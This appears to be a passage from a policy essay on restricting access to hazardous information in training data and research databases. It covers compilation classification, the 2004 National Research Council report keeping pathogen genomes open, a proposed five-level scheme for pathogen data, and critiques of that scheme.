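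The Act is a clear example of lawmakers deliberately keeping public information hard to search. Congress didn't make any single scenario secret, and the people the plans were meant to inform could still get them easily. But comparing plants across the country was difficult, both for attackers choosing among targets and for researchers and journalists.

This worked, as far as it did, because one agency held the whole collection and Congress acted about six weeks after the plans were due. The curators of a web corpus have no such control, and nobody could train a model on ten documents a month. The closest equivalent to a reading room would be a logged search page with a query limit. Rationing would suit a short list of hazardous documents much better than a whole corpus.

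### Classifying a compilation

US secrecy rules have a narrower test for collections. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, allows officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items only if it reveals an association or relationship that the separate items do not. That connection must itself meet the normal standards for classification.

Suppose a military base orders fuel, food and spare parts from three suppliers, and each invoice is unclassified. Officials could classify the set if the invoices together revealed when a unit was going to deploy, but not if they revealed only what the base buys, even if it was convenient to have them in one folder.

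The normal classification standards also apply. An official with classification authority must judge that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe that damage. The information must fall into one of the order's categories, and it can't be basic scientific research that isn't clearly related to national security. The US government must also own the information, control it or have had it produced. So this rule doesn't let officials classify a corpus that a company or non-profit builds from public web pages, though it could apply to a training set that a government agency builds from its own records.

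The rule is still useful for thinking about private corpora because it separates aggregation that reveals something the parts don't from aggregation that makes the parts easier to use. The 1999 Act dealt with the second kind, since each scenario already described its own consequences and a ranking only saved work. Deduplication and quality filtering also save work without revealing any new relationship between documents. An expert's selection of dangerous papers comes closer to meeting the compilation test, because it shows which of many thousands of papers the expert thought were worth worrying about, which no single paper reveals. By this standard, the safety researchers who restricted their lists of public documents had a better reason than the curators of Dolma or FineWeb would have.

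### Why a scientific committee kept genome databases open

In 2003 the complete genomes of more than 100 disease-causing microbes were already free to download. Four US agencies, including the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Institutes of Health, paid for an expert committee to consider whether that should continue. The committee held a one-day workshop with about 40 scientists and policy experts. It considered whether to classify data, screen users, require them to register or leave access free. Its report, the National Research Council's *Seeking Security* (2004), recommended free access to the sequences, the annotations that explain them and the online tools for analysing them.

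The committee argued first that openness had worked well. During the 2003 SARS outbreak, researchers could respond quickly because they shared data and built on one another's findings. Nobody can predict which scientist will need which sequence, so any restriction risks keeping data from someone who needs it.

It also thought restrictions would fail in practice. A genome takes up only a few megabytes and is easy to pass on. Many sequences had been public for years, possibly in hundreds of places, and anyone refused access in the United States could try a database in another country.

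Finally, the committee argued that pathogen sequences aren't uniquely dangerous. Someone needs considerable skill to do harm with a sequence, and having the sequence doesn't solve the practical problems of an attack. Data on harmless microbes, or on the people and animals that a pathogen infects, could also help a skilled attacker. The committee therefore found no useful way to sort genome data by risk.

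At the start of the workshop, many participants saw registration as a reasonable compromise. The committee rejected it because a determined attacker would get around it. Drug companies and large laboratories also copied whole databases onto their own networks, where nobody could track individual searches. Scientists also worried that rivals would work out what they were studying. Most of these objections apply to a training corpus, which users also download whole and search in private.

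The National Research Council report is weaker as a judgement about danger. The agencies had asked for the views of working biologists and expected security officials to add their own. The committee did not estimate the risk. It recognised that the genomes were more useful together than separately, since scientists learn a great deal by comparing them, but it expected this to help defenders more than attackers. It concluded that open access would increase biosecurity "by a substantial margin", but did not explain how it had measured the margin.

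Its argument about skill also depends on the technology of the time. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026) describes how AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation are making capabilities once limited to state programmes available to other people. The committee itself recommended regular reviews in case new advances justified restricting some genome data.

### Biosecurity data levels

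AI models can learn patterns from biological data that no person could find by reading it. In 2025, more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data that could help someone use AI to develop biological weapons. Their statement followed a conference for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering.

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) sort data into five levels based on what they expect a model to learn from each kind. They start from experiments in which developers left viral data out of the training data for two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, and the models did worse on tasks involving viruses. If a model's ability comes from its training data, controlling access to that data may limit the ability.

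| Level | Data, in outline | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, the vast majority of biological data | Unrestricted |
| 1 | General genetic and structural data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access |
| 2 | Data on how viruses that could cause pandemics in animals spread between species and escape detection | Users prove their identity |
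| 3 | Data linking viruses likely to infect humans to traits such as transmissibility and resistance to treatment | Approval of each use |
| 4 | Data on variants of potential human pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than the natural forms | Screening beforehand |

At level 1, the data holder would log who uses the data, limit the size of downloads and watch for unusual activity. At levels 3 and 4, researchers would work inside a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that had passed a check could leave. OpenSAFELY already lets researchers study English health records this way. Researchers also couldn't take out the weights of a model they had trained on the most hazardous data.

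Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, get a decision by a guaranteed date and have a right of appeal. The rules would cover privately funded laboratories, which many US biosafety rules don't cover. Secure computers powerful enough for AI training are expensive, so Congress would have to help pay for them.

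The scheme assumes that the most worrying abilities will come from data linking a virus's genes to its behaviour, because that behaviour is hard to predict from genes alone. But some models already predict how well viruses will do from sequences alone. If larger models can do this in general, restricting levels 3 and 4 would achieve less, and Bloomfield and colleagues say they would have to revise the levels.

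NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has focused on the models instead. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (NTI, 2026) proposes tiers of access to these tools, with guidance on who counts as a legitimate user and how to verify them. The two proposals complement each other, because controls on a model do little if anyone can train a similar one on open data.

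### Supporters and critics

The data levels come from researchers at Johns Hopkins, RAND, Oxford, Stanford and Fordham. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), which many of the same people published in *Science*, asks governments and research funders to restrict a narrow set of pathogen data and preserve open access in almost every other area. *Bioinfohazards*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Jassi Pannu, one of the scheme's designers, gives an estimate of 1% for the share of data that would be restricted.

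Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) overstates support for the framework by reporting that more than 100 researchers endorsed it. The researchers' 2025 statement backed data controls in general, and its signatories may disagree about the framework's specific levels.

Other groups want something similar. RAND, whose 2004 study found little worth restricting, published a report in August 2026 with nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. The report's lead author, Steph Guerra, told Owens (2026, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*) that tiered access should reserve the "most misuse-relevant datasets" for legitimate scientists. This is compatible with RAND's 2004 finding, because the geographic data in that study had many substitutes and new laboratory results may have none. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, also proposes managed access to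 biological data, but mainly because American data sits in separate, incompatible collections and managed access could help scientists use more of it.

The usual objection, which Owens also raises, is that restrictions slow down science. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) favours investing in biological data and monitoring for worrying developments rather than broad restrictions. Because the data levels are narrow, the disagreement is partly about emphasis.

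A blog post from the University of Virginia, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), raises a more specific objection to the proposal, which its author otherwise admires. Scientists shared the first genome of the COVID-19 virus openly on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus enters human cells, and companies were using the results to design vaccines. Much of that work might have fallen under level 3 or 4. The scheme would lift restrictions during a serious outbreak, but in January 2020 nobody knew how serious this one would become. An expert panel would have had to decide without that evidence, perhaps before it had even met.

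This seems to me the best argument against the current design, though it doesn't defeat the idea. The rules could make data on any newly discovered human virus open by default for some months, unless a panel acted to restrict it. But an attacker could use the same data, and the restrictions would be weakest just when a new and poorly understood virus was spreading.

Some biologists doubt the threat of AI-designed viruses. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026) says that Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, both AI experts with experience of designing synthetic viruses, dismiss it. If they are right, restricting data would have drawbacks and little benefit. Kaelber, who works on AI and bioengineering, thinks they are complacent because AI tools already help moderately skilled people change existing viruses. But Kaelber also argues that these tools can't invent a virus from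 nothing, and that defence depends mainly on the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses. On that view, controls on data would at most supplement that ability.

### Public data and general web text

These proposals would leave existing data on the web. Bloomfield and colleagues limit theirs to newly created data. Yassif, writing for NTI in 2026, argues that removing public information about infectious disease would probably be futile and could harm research and public health. Yassif still favors acting now, on the grounds that laboratories have not yet produced most of the data that future biological models will need.

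This answers much of the 2004 committee's practical objection, since new datasets won't already have been copied. It also means the levels would have the least effect where the most data is already public. General viral sequences, at level 1, have been in open databases for decades, which is why Maiwald and colleagues could restore their filtered models so easily. The scheme is most likely to work at levels 3 and 4, where new data takes expensive experiments to produce and one laboratory may be the only source.

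The levels would hardly apply to general web text. Bloomfield and colleagues list genetic sequences, protein structures and laboratory measurements, and everything they don't list falls into level 0. Axios reports that Pannu is concerned about models trained on DNA, not standard versions of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A web page that explains a laboratory method would normally stay unrestricted, even if it was more useful to a novice than any table of measurements.

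The scheme could still affect web corpora indirectly. Crawlers can't collect data that a laboratory never posts, so future corpora would contain less of it. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest that the secure environments could block detailed protocols from leaving and release only summaries that nobody could act on, which might keep some written descriptions offline. These controls wouldn't require curators to do anything and wouldn't affect the text they already hold.

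The best-known AI laws on training data concern disclosure. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of their training data that covers the main public datasets and web domains. California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data since January 2026. Outsiders can use these summaries to learn which corpora a model was trained on. Neither requirement obliges a developer to publish the corpus, sets conditions for publishing it, or specifies which hazardous documents a curator should remove.

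Other laws still apply to datasets, including those on copyright, personal data and illegal images. US export controls cover some sensitive technical data but generally exempt published information, which comes close to writing the already-public claim into law.
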